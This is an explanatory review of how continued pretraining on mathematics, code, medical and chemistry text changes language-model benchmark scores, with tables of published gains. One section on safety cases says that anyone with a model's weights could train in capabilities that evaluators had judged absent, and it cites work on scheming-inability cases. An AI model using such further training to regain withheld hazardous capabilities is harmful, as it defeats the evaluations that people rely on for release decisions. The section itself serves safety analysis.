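# How much continued pretraining on specialist text improves AI models in science and security

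## What continued pretraining is and how its effect is measured

Continued pretraining takes an existing language model and trains it further on a large body of text, usually from one field such as medicine, chemistry, mathematics, program code or computer security. As in the original training, the model predicts the next piece of text, and the training software adjusts the model's parameters (its internal numbers) to make the correct prediction more probable. "Domain-adaptive pretraining" and "continual pretraining" are other names for nearly the same thing. The method is attractive partly because a hospital or security firm that starts from a published model avoids most of the cost of training one from scratch. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) puts the computing cost of a model with 32 billion parameters at about $2.75 million.

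### The stages of training

Developers first pretrain a model, starting from random parameters, on trillions of tokens of web pages, books and code. A token is the unit of text a model reads, about three quarters of an English word. Pretraining produces a base model, which can continue a text but does not reliably follow instructions. Post-training turns the base model into an assistant, usually through supervised fine-tuning on example questions and good answers, followed by training on preferences between answers and by reinforcement learning, which rewards good results. Chen, Zhuang and colleagues (2025), in *Dataset Construction for Training LLM to Learn Analog Circuit Knowledge*, sort current models along these lines into base, instruct and reasoning models. Reasoning models are instruct models with extra reinforcement learning for long problems.

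Many developers now add a stage between pretraining and post-training, called mid-training, which uses selected, often synthetic, specialist data. The Allen Institute for AI, which published its Olmo 3 pipeline in full, pretrained its models on up to 5.9 trillion tokens, then mid-trained them on 100 billion tokens of mathematics, code and question answering. Before post-training, it trained them on another 50 or 100 billion tokens to help them handle long documents.

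Researchers do not use the terms "continued pretraining" and "mid-training" consistently. *OctoThinker* (2025) repeats a report that the word "mid-training" first appeared in an OpenAI job description in mid-2024, and offers its own definition because there is no agreed one. *A Survey on LLM Mid-Training* (Tu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes mid-training as a bridge between pretraining and post-training. *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (Zhang, Neubig and Yue, 2025) notes that some researchers call that same stage continued pretraining. *Notes on Midtraining* (Wolfe, 2026) distinguishes the two mostly by who owns the starting model. Continued pretraining often starts from another organisation's model, as when Cursor built its coding model Composer 2 on Kimi-K2.5, while mid-training is a planned step in a developer's own pipeline.

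Liu, Neubig and Xiong (2025), in *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions*, distinguish continued pretraining from mid-training by mixture ratio, the share of specialist text in the data. Under their definition, continued pretraining uses only specialist text, while mid-training also includes some general text. The term "continued pretraining" is commonly used more loosely. For example, Xu, Turki and colleagues (2026), in *Apertus 1.5*, use it for their upgrade of two finished Swiss models, although they kept general web text in the data throughout.

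The number of tokens used in continued pretraining varies enormously. Xu and colleagues trained the smaller of their models on about 4 trillion more tokens, which is more than a quarter of its original 15 trillion, though much of this was images and sound. Chen and colleagues used 20 textbooks on analogue circuits, which came to 7.26 million tokens.

### What the training optimises

For a text of N tokens, the training software minimises the loss

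L = −(1/N) · Σ log p(xₖ | x₁, …, xₖ₋₁), summed over k = 1 to N,

where xₖ is the k-th token and p is the probability that the model gave to it after seeing the tokens before it. If the model gives every true token a probability of 10%, the loss is 2.30 (with natural logarithms). At 11% it is 2.21. Nothing in the formula refers to facts or skills. They improve because a text about enzymes is easier to predict for a model whose parameters encode something about enzymes. Researchers fit formulas that predict how the loss falls as the dose grows, but a lower loss does not by itself tell anyone which test scores will rise.

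Older models of the BERT type, which Google introduced in 2018, use a variant in which the software hides a random share of the words and the model fills them in from the text on both sides.

Supervised fine-tuning uses the same logarithmic penalty as continued pretraining but applies it to different tokens. Continued pretraining on a textbook chapter counts every token, while fine-tuning on a question and its answer counts only the tokens in the answer. Fine-tuning data is scarcer than raw text because a person or a model has to write the answers. Some developers combine the two methods. Xu and colleagues included roughly 3 billion tokens of instruction data in the last part of their main training run, and computed the loss on that data only for the assistant's replies.

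In reinforcement learning, the model produces its own attempts instead of training on target text. A program or a second model scores the attempts, and the update makes high-scoring ones more probable. The method can only reward attempts the model actually produces, so it depends heavily on earlier training. Zhang and colleagues tested this by training very small models (100 million parameters) on artificial arithmetic problems in different story settings. Reinforcement learning failed to carry the skill over to a setting that had made up 0% or 0.1% of the pretraining data, but when the share was 1%, results improved on even the hardest problems. The 1% figure may not hold for chemistry or security, but the experiment gives a reason why developers train on specialist text before reinforcement learning.

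### The early specialist models

Google trained BERT on Wikipedia and a collection of books. In *BioBERT*, Lee, Yoon and colleagues (2019) continued its training on biomedical abstracts (4.5 billion words), full articles (13.5 billion words), or both. They then fine-tuned the resulting models to mark the names of diseases and genes, classify relations between them, and answer questions using a given passage.

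*SciBERT* (Beltagy, Lo and Cohan, 2019) trained four versions of a model on 1.14 million scientific papers. Two continue from BERT and the two with a new scientific vocabulary start from scratch, so SciBERT is only partly an example of continued pretraining, though people often cite it as one. SciBERT beat BERT by an average of 2.11 points in F1, a score out of 100 that balances missed items against false alarms. The new vocabulary accounted for about 0.6 of those points.

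Each of these projects dealt with one model and one kind of text. In *Don't Stop Pretraining*, Gururangan, Marasović and colleagues (2020) compared four fields. They continued training RoBERTa, a stronger relative of BERT, on text from each field and fine-tuned each version on two classification tasks. As a control, they also ran every task on a version trained on text from the wrong field. Scores are F1, averaged over five runs.

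| Field and dose | Loss before → after | Task | Starting model | Matching text | Wrong-field text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biomedical papers, 7.55bn tokens | 1.32 → 0.99 | Chemical–protein relations | 81.9 | 84.2 | 79.4 |
| | | Roles of sentences in abstracts | 87.2 | 87.6 | 86.9 |
| Computer science papers, 8.10bn | 1.63 → 1.34 | Purpose of citations | 63.0 | 75.4 | 66.4 |
| | | Relations between terms | 77.3 | 80.8 | 79.2 |
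| News, 6.66bn | 1.08 → 1.16 | Partisan slant | 86.6 | 88.2 | 76.4 |
| | | Topic | 93.9 | 93.9 | 93.5 |
| Product reviews, 2.11bn | 2.10 → 1.93 | Helpfulness of review | 65.1 | 66.5 | 65.1 |
| | | Sentiment of film review | 95.0 | 95.4 | 94.1 |

Biomedical and computer science papers shared the fewest frequently used words with RoBERTa's original training text, and training on them brought the larger gains. Gururangan and colleagues concluded that the further a field is from the original text, the larger the potential gain. In the control, training on text from the wrong field lowered the score on five of the eight tasks, which rules out the idea that any extra text helps. The evidence that gains grow with distance is weaker than the finding's fame suggests, because it depends heavily on the citation task. That task has only 139 test examples, and the starting model's scores on it had a standard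 deviation of 5.8 points between runs. Without it, the gains in the two distant fields range from 0.4 to 3.5 points.

Later work mostly agrees. Liu and colleagues found that adding code to the training of a one-billion-parameter model cut its loss on Python by 0.286, while no mixture they tried cut the loss on a set of science questions by more than 0.002. *A Causal Language Modeling Detour Improves Encoder Continued Pretraining* (Touchent and de la Clergerie, 2026) reports mixed results. Its French starting model had seen only general web text, while the English one had probably already seen biomedical papers. With a new recipe that switches between two training objectives, training on 10 billion biomedical tokens added 4.9 points in French and 2.9 in English, as the distance idea predicts. With the ordinary recipe, the gains were nearly the same, at 2.2 and 2.4. The two languages also had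 different tests.

### Ways of stating a gain

Suppose a model answers 60% of a chemistry test correctly before continued pretraining and 70% after. Researchers could accurately report this as a gain of 10 percentage points, a relative rise of 17% (10 divided by 60), or a 25% reduction in errors, which fall from 40% to 30%. Relative rises make gains look large for weak starting models, since going from 5% to 10% is a "100% improvement". Error reduction makes gains look large for strong ones, since going from 95% to 97.5% halves the errors. Percentage points are the plainest unit, but they also need careful interpretation when the test is multiple choice.

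With four options per question, random guessing scores 25% on average. If a model answers some questions correctly without guessing and picks at random on the rest, the share it answers without guessing is (score − 25%) / 75%.

| | Before | After | Points gained | Relative rise | Errors removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw score | 60% | 70% | 10 | 17% | 25% |
| Corrected for guessing | 47% | 60% | 13 | 29% | 25% |

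The correction makes the gain look larger and changes what low scores mean. A model that scores 27% on such a test has done little better than guessing. Ettinger and colleagues pooled related tests and devised substitute measures because some of their small trial models scored at chance on certain tasks or differed by less than the noise of the test. The number of questions also matters. The partisan-slant task in the table above has 65 test articles, so each one is worth about 1.5 points, nearly the whole reported gain of 1.6.

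### Why the starting model is the right comparison

BioBERT shows why gains should be measured against the starting model. Its abstract reports improvements of 0.62 points in recognising names and 12.24 in answering questions, both over the best earlier systems. BERT, its starting model, scored 2.01 points below those systems on the first task and 7.0 above them on the second, so BioBERT's gains over BERT were 2.63 and 5.24 points. The abstract's figures therefore understate the effect of the biomedical text on recognising names and more than double it on answering questions. Touchent and de la Clergerie's headline gain of 2.8 points for French is also an understatement, because it compares their recipe with the ordinary one and leaves out what the ordinary one had already added.

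Even a gain over the starting model may come from something other than continued pretraining. Chen and colleagues raised a 32-billion-parameter model's score on a test of circuit knowledge by 15.67 points, to 84.59%. But they had 112.65 million tokens of questions and answers for fine-tuning, compared with 7.26 million tokens of raw textbook text, and they found that continued pretraining added little once fine-tuning followed. In a fair test, the starting model gets the same fine-tuning and prompts, but no continued pretraining on the specialist text.

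### Forgetting and contamination

Specialist training can weaken a model's general skills, which researchers call forgetting. Liu and colleagues measured it as loss on ordinary web text held out of training, where lower is better. After fine-tuning on Python, a 160-million-parameter model had a web-text loss of 5.25 with no extra code beforehand, 5.08 if its earlier training had included a mix with 20% code, and 5.37 if that training had switched to pure code. The mix also led to a lower loss on Python than pure code did, at 2.13 against 2.22. But the mix started much earlier in training than the pure code, so timing may explain part of the difference.

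Developers usually limit the loss of general skill by mixing general text into the training data. Xu and colleagues cite a trial in which 10% general text was too little to protect a model's text scores while it learned to process images. In their own main training stages, they kept the text share between 41% and 75%. Developers can also merge an earlier and a later copy of the model, which Wolfe says recovers much of the general skill.

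Contamination occurs when test questions, or the sources they were written from, appear in the training data, and it inflates the measured gain. Specialist collections are especially exposed because the same textbooks and exam sites supply both the training text and the tests. Ettinger and colleagues also warn that if mid-training data contains the test, later reinforcement learning can appear to work even with meaningless rewards. Text that only resembles the test can raise scores too. Gururangan and colleagues trained on the unlabelled text of each task's own training set, with no answers or test items, and on five of the eight tasks this beat training on a collection of billions of tokens from the field. That is a legitimate technique, but a collection that happens to share its origin with a test will have the same effect unintentionally.

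### Inability arguments

The size of these gains matters for safety because some developers defend releasing a model by arguing that it lacks the capability to cause a given harm. Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Cases*, describe the usual form of this inability argument. Evaluators choose proxy tests, which measure knowledge that accompanies a hazardous ability but is not itself hazardous. They fine-tune the model on demonstrations to bring out anything hidden, and if it still fails, they infer that it lacks the ability. The argument also assumes that the model will keep failing after people modify it. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) gives a sample claim that the system cannot cause serious harm "regardless of how it is modified or used". Continued pretraining could undermine such a claim. A short fine-tuning run mostly draws out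 knowledge the model already has, whereas training on billions of specialist tokens may add knowledge it lacked when tested. Anyone with a copy of the model and enough computing power can do this training. Clymer and colleagues recommend a safety margin between what the model can do and what would be dangerous, and how wide it must be depends on how much later training can add. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) argues that, even without later training, behavioural tests of an opaque model cannot on their own support a high-stakes decision to deploy it.

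### The kinds of study

The published measurements come from five kinds of study, and they can bear different amounts of weight.

- Developers' before-and-after reports set a specialist model beside its starting model. They cover the most fields and the largest doses, but the developer picks the tests, and the fine-tuning often changes along with the text.
- Independent re-tests put both models through the same questions with the same prompts, and so show how much of an announced gain survives outside the developer's own set-up.
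- Controlled experiments change one thing at a time, such as the dose or the mixture ratio. They can establish causes, though mostly on models far smaller than those in use.
- Scaling-law studies fit a formula to many training runs and check it against runs that the formula has not seen. They show how predictable the loss is, and only indirectly what happens to test scores.
- Experiments that withhold hazardous material from pretraining, or restore it later, show how much further training it takes to bring back a missing capability. They come closest to the premise that an inability argument needs, but they rely on proxy tests.

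## Developers' before-and-after reports in mathematics and code

The largest gains developers have published from continued pretraining are in mathematics and programming. Most of these training runs used tens or hundreds of billions of tokens.

Four tests appear in most of these reports. GSM8K contains school word problems, and MATH contains harder problems from school competitions. In both, the model writes out a solution and a program compares the final answer with the correct one. In HumanEval and MBPP, the model writes short Python functions, which the testing software runs to check them. None of the four is multiple choice, so guessing adds almost nothing to a score, and scores before continued pretraining can be close to zero.

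### From Minerva to DeepSeekMath

Google's Minerva established the approach for mathematics. In *Solving Quantitative Reasoning Problems with Language Models*, Lewkowycz, Andreassen and colleagues (2022) further trained PaLM, a general Google model, on 38.5 billion tokens of web pages and scientific papers, keeping the formulas when they cleaned the pages. Smaller versions trained on more tokens. The 8-billion-parameter version trained on 164 billion, about four passes through the text, while the 540-billion-parameter version trained on 26 billion, less than one pass. The largest version still gained the most on the MATH benchmark, 24.8 points compared with 12.6 for the smallest. Lewkowycz and colleagues considered it highly undertrained, so more training might have increased its gain.

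Meta trained Llama 2 on 500 billion more tokens (a trillion for the largest size) to produce a family of programming models, described in *Code Llama* (Rozière, Gehring and colleagues, 2023). Of these tokens, 85% were code, 8% text about code and 7% general text. The gains on HumanEval range from 15.9 to 26.2 points and do not shrink as the models grow. The smallest Code Llama, with 7 billion parameters, scored 33.5%, compared with 30.5% for the largest Llama 2, with 70 billion. Training on a further 100 billion tokens, three quarters of them Python, added another 4.3 to 7.3 points.

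In *LLEMMA*, Azerbayev, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2023) continued training Code Llama on a 55-billion-token collection of scientific papers, mathematical web pages and mathematical code. The 34-billion-parameter Llemma model trained on 50 billion tokens and gained 21.9 points on GSM8K and 12.8 on MATH. The smaller model was meant to train on 200 billion tokens, but its run failed at step 42,000 of 48,000, so the actual total was nearer 170 billion.

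Shao, Wang and colleagues (2024) reported the largest gain, in *DeepSeekMath*. They gathered 120 billion tokens of mathematical web pages by training a classifier on known examples, using it to search a huge web archive, and having people label the sites where it found the most such pages. They then trained a 7-billion-parameter coding model on 500 billion tokens, a little over half of them from this collection. The model gained 35.2 points on GSM8K and 23.7 on MATH, where it outscored a Minerva model with 77 times as many parameters. The abstract gives a MATH score of 51.7%, but 15.5 points of that came from later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning.

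By this time some general models did well on the easier test without specialist training. Mistral 7B solved 41.2% of GSM8K. Lin, Gou and colleagues (2024), in *RHO-1*, trained it on 15 billion tokens of mathematical web pages, and its score rose by only 1.7 points, although its score on MATH rose by 10.6. They then ran the training again with a different loss. They first trained a reference model on half a billion tokens of carefully chosen mathematics. For each token x in the web pages, they computed

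excess loss(x) = loss of the model in training on x − loss of the reference model on x.

A token's value is high when the reference model predicts it easily and the model in training does not yet. When Lin and colleagues counted only the 70% of tokens with the highest values, the same web pages produced gains of 25.7 and 19.4 points. Part of these gains came from the chosen half-billion tokens, since they determined which web tokens counted. Some of the half-billion were synthetic text from GPT models.

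| Starting model → result | Dose (tokens) | First test | Second test |
|---|---|---|---|
| PaLM 8B → Minerva | 164bn | GSM8K 4.1 → 16.2 (+12.1) | MATH 1.5 → 14.1 (+12.6) |
| PaLM 62B → Minerva | 109bn | GSM8K 33.0 → 52.4 (+19.4) | MATH 4.4 → 27.6 (+23.2) |
| PaLM 540B → Minerva | 26bn | GSM8K 56.5 → 58.8 (+2.3) | MATH 8.8 → 33.6 (+24.8) |
| Llama 2 7B → Code Llama | 500bn | HumanEval 12.2 → 33.5 (+21.3) | MBPP 20.8 → 41.4 (+20.6) |
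| Llama 2 13B → Code Llama | 500bn | HumanEval 20.1 → 36.0 (+15.9) | MBPP 27.6 → 47.0 (+19.4) |
| Llama 2 34B → Code Llama | 500bn | HumanEval 22.6 → 48.8 (+26.2) | MBPP 33.8 → 55.0 (+21.2) |
| Llama 2 70B → Code Llama | 1,000bn | HumanEval 30.5 → 53.0 (+22.5) | MBPP 45.4 → 62.4 (+17.0) |
| Code Llama 7B → Llemma | 200bn planned | GSM8K 10.5 → 36.4 (+25.9) | MATH 4.5 → 18.0 (+13.5) |
| Code Llama 34B → Llemma | 50bn | GSM8K 29.6 → 51.5 (+21.9) | MATH 12.2 → 25.0 (+12.8) |
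| DeepSeek-Coder 7B → DeepSeekMath | 500bn | GSM8K 29.0 → 64.2 (+35.2) | MATH 12.5 → 36.2 (+23.7) |
| Mistral 7B, ordinary training | 15bn | GSM8K 41.2 → 42.9 (+1.7) | MATH 11.6 → 22.2 (+10.6) |
| Mistral 7B, selected tokens | 10.5bn of 15bn | GSM8K 41.2 → 66.9 (+25.7) | MATH 11.6 → 31.0 (+19.4) |

### New solutions or more reliable ones

A score can rise because a model has learned to do something new, or because it now does reliably what it used to do occasionally. The difference matters for arguments that a model can't do a task, because a model that succeeded once in a hundred attempts before further training already had the capability.

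Rozière and colleagues reported that the largest Llama 2 model solved 30.5% of HumanEval problems on the first attempt and 87.0% within a hundred attempts. The largest Code Llama model solved 53.0% and 96.2%, so much of the gain at this size was in reliability. At 7 billion parameters, the share solved within a hundred attempts rose from 44.4% to 85.9%. This was about twice the gain on first attempts, and it shows that the small model had acquired solutions it almost never produced before.

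In mathematics, the measured gain depends heavily on how the model is allowed to answer. When Azerbayev and colleagues let their models write a Python program and use its output, the larger Llemma's gain over Code Llama on MATH fell from 12.8 points to 3.6, because Code Llama could already solve many of the problems by programming. Some of the gain in written answers came from giving valid answers more often. On 32 multiple-choice questions from an American college entrance exam, the smaller Code Llama scored 9.4%, below the 25% expected from guessing, largely because it often failed to finish with a valid answer. The smaller Llemma scored 53.1%.

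Sampling several answers and taking the most common one can improve a model's score more than mathematical training does. When researchers did this with 40 answers per question from the largest PaLM, its GSM8K score rose from 56.5% to 74.4%. Mathematical training, which turned PaLM into Minerva, raised the single-answer score by 2.3 points. With voting, Minerva scored 78.5%, about 4 points higher than PaLM with voting.

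Later fine-tuning also narrows differences between base models. When Lin and colleagues fine-tuned both of their Mistral models on the same 69,000 worked solutions, which use Python, the advantage from selecting tokens fell from 24.0 points to 3.8 on GSM8K and from 8.8 to 3.4 on MATH. The gap between two finished assistants can therefore be much smaller than the gap between their base models.

### Gains from newer starting models

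Developers now train general models on large amounts of mathematics and code from the start, which leaves less for continued pretraining to add. Recent reports still include double-digit gains, but mostly for starting models that were weaker than the best models of their time.

In *Rewriting Pre-Training Data Boosts LLM Performance in Math and Code*, Fujii, Tajima and colleagues (2025) removed Python files that would not run or that broke style rules, then had Llama 3.3 70B rewrite the rest into clear, self-contained examples. They trained a much smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B, on 50 billion tokens, 16% of them code. It scored 17.0 points higher on HumanEval with the resulting collection, SwallowCode, than with a rival collection. The two rounds of rewriting contributed about 14 points and the filters 1 or 2. For mathematics, training on a rewritten collection, SwallowMath, gave scores 12.4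 points higher on GSM8K and 7.6 higher on MATH than training on the original pages, although mathematics made up less than 5% of the training data.

These figures compare one collection with another under the same budget. They do not measure gains over the starting model, though SwallowCode did lift Llama above its original HumanEval score. They also include the effect of anything the larger model added when it rewrote the text. Fujii and colleagues avoided stronger starting models such as Qwen 2.5 and Qwen 3 because, they wrote, extra data for those models "yields only marginal gains". Their study did not measure this, but their expert judgement carries some weight because they have an interest in showing large effects.

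*OctoThinker* supports the same reading. Its team started with Meta's Llama 3.2 models, on which reinforcement learning for mathematics worked badly. The 3-billion-parameter model gained little, and its answers degenerated into repetition until they hit the length limit. The team then trained the Llama models further, first on 200 billion tokens of mainly mathematical text and then on 20 billion tokens rich in worked solutions. The first stage consistently improved results on 14 mathematics tests by 10–20%. After both stages and reinforcement learning, the models matched Qwen 2.5 models of the same size, which belong to a general model family that anyone could already download.

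The same project shows that a before-and-after test can miss a gain. In runs of up to 100 billion tokens, more mid-training led to better results after reinforcement learning, often without immediately improving the mid-trained model's own scores. Two collections of mathematical web pages also gave fairly similar gains at first, but after reinforcement learning one had brought a significant improvement and the other a marginal one.

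Text about software has had much less effect than code. In *Pre-Training on Software Engineering Texts*, Peña and Herbold (2026) collected bug reports, forum posts and research abstracts, masked out the code blocks, and trained 16 models on 3.3 billion tokens of the remaining text. They fine-tuned the versions of each model from before and after this training on 20 tasks, such as recognising bug reports and estimating how much effort a job would take. The average score rose from 71.0% to 72.9%, but with this amount of training, none of the 16 changes passed their threshold for a decisive result. Scores fell by 0.1 and 0.3 points for the two Llama 3.2 models, the most recent general models in the study that were built to predict the next token.

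Some of the models with the lowest starting scores improved the most, led by the large version of RoBERTa, which gained 9.4 points. But that model had started almost 14 points below the smaller version, which suggests that fine-tuning had failed on some tasks and that the gain was partly a recovery. Peña and Herbold also used a maximum learning rate (the size of each adjustment to the parameters) a tenth of the smaller Llemma's, and Code Llama's continued pretraining used about 150 times as much text as theirs. Their result is good evidence that a modest amount of text about programming does little for a recent model, but weak evidence about larger amounts.

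### Why these fields respond strongly

The kind of text matters more than its subject. Shao and colleagues trained their 7-billion-parameter coding model on 40 billion tokens from scientific papers alone, and its GSM8K score fell slightly, from 29.0% to 28.1%. A second collection, mostly papers, lowered it to 23.6%. Web pages probably did better because teaching pages and forum answers work through the routine steps that papers tend to skip. The rewriting by Fujii and colleagues fits this explanation, since their instructions asked for clear step-by-step solutions. Shao and colleagues say that papers may still help larger models, or help when combined with other text.

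Low starting scores leave room for large gains. The same training raised the largest Minerva model's score by 24.8 points on MATH, where it started at 8.8%, and by 2.3 points on GSM8K, where it started at 56.5%. MATH problems, with their formal notation, also resemble the training text more closely, which explains part of the difference. However, a low starting score does not guarantee a gain. When Lin and colleagues put TinyLlama, a 1.1-billion-parameter model, through ordinary training on the same 15 billion tokens as Mistral, its MATH score fell from 3.2% to 2.4%.

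Automatic checking helps developers filter training data for code. Fujii and colleagues used Python's compiler to discard the 9.7% of files with invalid syntax, and no comparable tool exists for biology articles. For the fine-tuned version of Code Llama, Rozière and colleagues had models write both problems and solutions, ran the solutions, and kept about 14,000 that passed their tests. Checking also makes improvement easy to measure, but only partly, because a correct final answer earns full marks on GSM8K and MATH even if the reasoning before it is wrong.

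Evidence is mixed for another common explanation, that learning to program improves mathematical reasoning. After 500 billion tokens of mostly code, the smallest Llama 2 went from 11.8% to 10.5% on GSM8K and from 3.2% to 4.5% on MATH, according to Azerbayev and colleagues. Shao and colleagues tested the idea directly by training a model with 1.3 billion parameters on 400 billion tokens of either code or general text, then on 150 billion tokens of mathematics. Starting with code led to final scores 2.8 points higher on GSM8K and 0.9 higher on MATH. When they mixed the code and mathematics instead, the model did worse on written answers than after mathematics alone (17.6% against 20.5% on GSM8K), but much better when it could answer by writing a program (19.7% against 11.4%).

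In the largest test of whether training on code improves mathematical reasoning, code lowered the scores. *What Really Improves Mathematical Reasoning* (Zhao, Fang and colleagues, 2026) compared models trained from scratch on a collection of 10 trillion tokens, with and without standalone program code. Both versions of the collection kept pages that mix code with explanation. Training with standalone code lowered mathematics scores by 14.38% on average. The effect was negligible on GSM8K, but scores fell by 22.64% on MATH and 47.16% on OlympiadBench, a test of olympiad problems. These appear to be relative changes, so on a hard test where scores are low, a drop of a few points is a large percentage.

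Zhao and colleagues held the total number of tokens fixed, so when they removed the code they replaced it with more of everything else, including mathematics. Their experiment therefore tests whether code is a better use of those tokens than the rest of the collection, and for hard mathematics it is not. It is weaker evidence about continued pretraining of a finished model, where the code is added to the earlier training data.

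In a second experiment, the researchers looked for training text that does help. They trained a classifier to recognise code by its structure, used it to find mathematical texts with a similar structure, and raised the share of these texts while keeping the total amount of mathematics the same. The chosen texts were long and set out their steps explicitly. Scores rose by 23.17% on MATH and 47.78% on OlympiadBench, fell by 6.29% on GSM8K, and hardly changed on programming tests. Together with the experiments by Shao and colleagues, this suggests that code mainly teaches a model to solve problems by writing programs, while texts that show their steps teach it to reason through hard problems in words.

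Transfer from mathematics to code is uneven too. In the models Zhao and colleagues trained, mathematical data raised results by 37.11% on competitive programming problems from Codeforces but lowered results by 17.30% on a test of predicting what a piece of code will do.

### Test choice, bundled changes and saturation

When Fujii and colleagues rewrote the code in their training data in a consistent style, scores on MBPP fell by about 10 points. They found that the trained model used tidy function names, while the test's checking program looked for the original, irregular ones. They then excluded MBPP from all their comparisons. Their explanation is convincing, but excluding the test can still make the results look better than they should, because a user who needs code to fit existing names would have met the same problem.

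Most of these projects also changed several things at once. Besides training on more code, Code Llama learned to fill gaps in the middle of a program and to handle longer documents. The 34-billion-parameter version skipped the gap-filling training and had the largest HumanEval gain, so even comparing the different sizes does not isolate the effect of size. DeepSeekMath's training data contained 20% code and 10% general text, and training began from a checkpoint saved shortly before the coding model was finished. The published starting scores may belong to the finished version, in which case the true gain is slightly larger.

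In the experiment by Shao and colleagues, 400 billion tokens of general text left the small model's GSM8K score at 2.9% and raised its MATH score only from 3.0% to 3.2%. The gains there came from the specialist text rather than from extra text of any kind, as with RoBERTa, and the same is probably true of most gains in the table.

Small differences between reports mean little, because each team uses its own prompts and scoring software. The larger Llemma model scored 51.5% on GSM8K in its developers' tests, 54.0% in tests by Shao and colleagues, and 54.2% in tests by Lin and colleagues. Lin and colleagues also used only a subset of MATH, because public training sets included some of its test questions.

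Strong models have little room left to improve on the old tests. Shao and colleagues listed GPT-4 at 92.0% on GSM8K and Google's Gemini Ultra at 94.4% in early 2024, so neither could have gained 35 points as DeepSeekMath did. A developer who starts from a leading model today has to use harder tests, and a 10-point gain on those cannot be compared directly with a 10-point gain in the table.

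## Developers' before-and-after reports in medicine, chemistry and astronomy

Most reports from medicine, chemistry and astronomy describe gains of 1 to 8 percentage points, well below the 20 or more that were common in mathematics and code. Most of the tests also differ from those in mathematics and code because they use multiple-choice questions about facts, which recent general models already answer well. The big exception is chemical notation, where general models start near zero and one project added more than 50 points.

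### Medicine

Meditron and BioMistral are the best-known early attempts. A team led by the Swiss university EPFL made Meditron in 2023 by training Llama 2 on about 48 billion tokens, mostly from medical papers and abstracts. The team reported that Meditron scored about 3 points higher on average than the best Llama 2 model the team had fine-tuned. BioMistral followed in 2024. Its developers trained an instruct version of Mistral 7B on articles from PubMed Central, a free archive of biomedical papers, and reported that it beat other open medical models. A later study that compared medical models directly with the models they were built from found much less improvement.

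Doll, Schulze Buschhoff and colleagues (2026), in *Can Continual Pre-training Bridge the Performance Gap*, applied a similar method to German. Good medical text is scarce in German, so they had a language model label about 260,000 web pages as medical or not, trained a small classifier on the labels, and ran it over a public web collection. The classifier kept 7.3 million of 428 million pages, or about 10 billion tokens. They trained three instruct models on two passes through this text, then merged each trained model's parameters with those of its starting model, mainly to restore the ability to follow instructions. They called the resulting models DeFineMed.

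The scores below are averages over three sets of German multiple-choice questions and 500 machine-translated questions from medical exams.

| Starting model | Dose (tokens) | Before | After continued pretraining | After merging |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 25.1bn | 49.7 | 56.3 (+6.6) | 56.5 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 22.1bn | 59.1 | 64.9 (+5.8) | 65.3 |
| Mistral Small 24B | 19.2bn | 71.9 | 73.5 (+1.6) | 74.9 |

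The gain shrinks as the starting score rises. Each average has a standard error of about 1.6 points, so the largest model's gain from continued pretraining could be noise.

Nearly half of Qwen2.5's 5.8-point gain came from training on more German text of any kind. As a control, Doll and colleagues trained the model on the same number of tokens from random German web pages, fewer than 1% of which were medical, and its average rose by 2.6 points. The medical text therefore added about 3.2 points. On the exam questions, the model trained on random pages scored slightly higher than the one trained on medical text, at 53.2% against 52.6%. The researchers did not run this control on the two Mistral models, so the share of those models' gains that came from additional German text is unknown.

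BioMistral averaged 43.6% on these German tests, about 6 points below the general Mistral 7B in the table. Language may also explain this gap, because BioMistral's training text was mainly English. But the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of that training, because BioMistral's developers started from an earlier release of Mistral.

The multiple-choice tests also missed some damage. Doll and colleagues had GPT-4.1-mini compare the merged and starting models' written answers to medical questions. The merged Qwen model won about two thirds of its comparisons, but the merged 24-billion-parameter model lost to its starting model, even though its test average had risen by 3 points. The merged Mistral 7B mixed languages in 207 of 216 answers, compared with 12 before. Continued pretraining also caused some forgetting. It lowered the largest model's score on a German version of the GSM8K word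 problems from 65.0% to 53.8%, although both smaller models improved.

*BioMamba* (Yue, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) measures the effect on loss more directly. The researchers continued training five models with between 130 million and 2.7 billion parameters. They went through about 520 million tokens three times, with 80% of the tokens from PubMed abstracts and the rest from general text. On held-out PubMed abstracts, perplexity (the exponential of the loss, so lower is better) fell by 7% to 11%, with the largest fall in the smallest model. Accuracy on six general tests stayed within 3 points of the starting models, so there was little forgetting.

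Two other measurements suggest that part of this fall came from learning the layout and typical phrasing of the sources, which can improve a model's predictions without teaching it many new facts. Perplexity fell by only 1.6% to 3.8% on another set of PubMed text, but by 14% to 19% on Wikipedia text, even though Wikipedia made up only a tenth of the training data and the starting models had already seen a great deal of general text. The models did still gain some useful knowledge or skill. After the same fine-tuning, the biomedical versions scored higher than the starting models at every size on a 200-question test about research abstracts.

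### Chemistry

Some chemistry tests are written in ordinary language, such as exams on reactions or the periodic table. Others require the model to read or write molecular notation, most commonly SMILES, which represents a molecule as a line of characters. Ethanol, for example, is CCO. Web pages contain plenty of chemistry in words but little SMILES, so a general model starts out much weaker at notation than at questions in words.

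ChemDFM was an early chemistry model trained on a large amount of raw text. Han, Wan and colleagues (2024), in their survey *From Generalist to Specialist*, report that this text included 34 billion tokens from 3.9 million papers and 49 million tokens from about 1,400 books. They knew of no other chemistry language model of its type whose developers had pretrained it on a collection of chemistry text. They also cite a study that ranked ChemDFM as the best open model for chemistry, but that ranking does not compare it with the model it was built from. Its developers also fine-tuned it on chemistry questions, many of them from exams, which probably explains some of its advantage on tests.

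Published scores allow a more recent model, ECNU-ChemGPT, to be compared with its starting model, but its developers used fine-tuning rather than continued pretraining. In *A Large Language Model for Chemistry and Retrosynthesis Predictions*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Qwen2 72B on about 2 million questions and answers that language models had written from more than 400 textbooks and a list of basic chemical terms. The fine-tuning adjusted added parameters equal to about 1% of the model. On university-level chemistry questions in Chinese, the score rose from 79.17% to 83.33%.

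That rise of 4.16 points is weak evidence, because the two scores match 19 and 20 correct answers out of 24, so the gain may be a single question. Across all the developers' tests, the average improvement over Qwen2 was 2.18%, which they call moderate. A strong general model had probably already learned most of what the textbooks contain.

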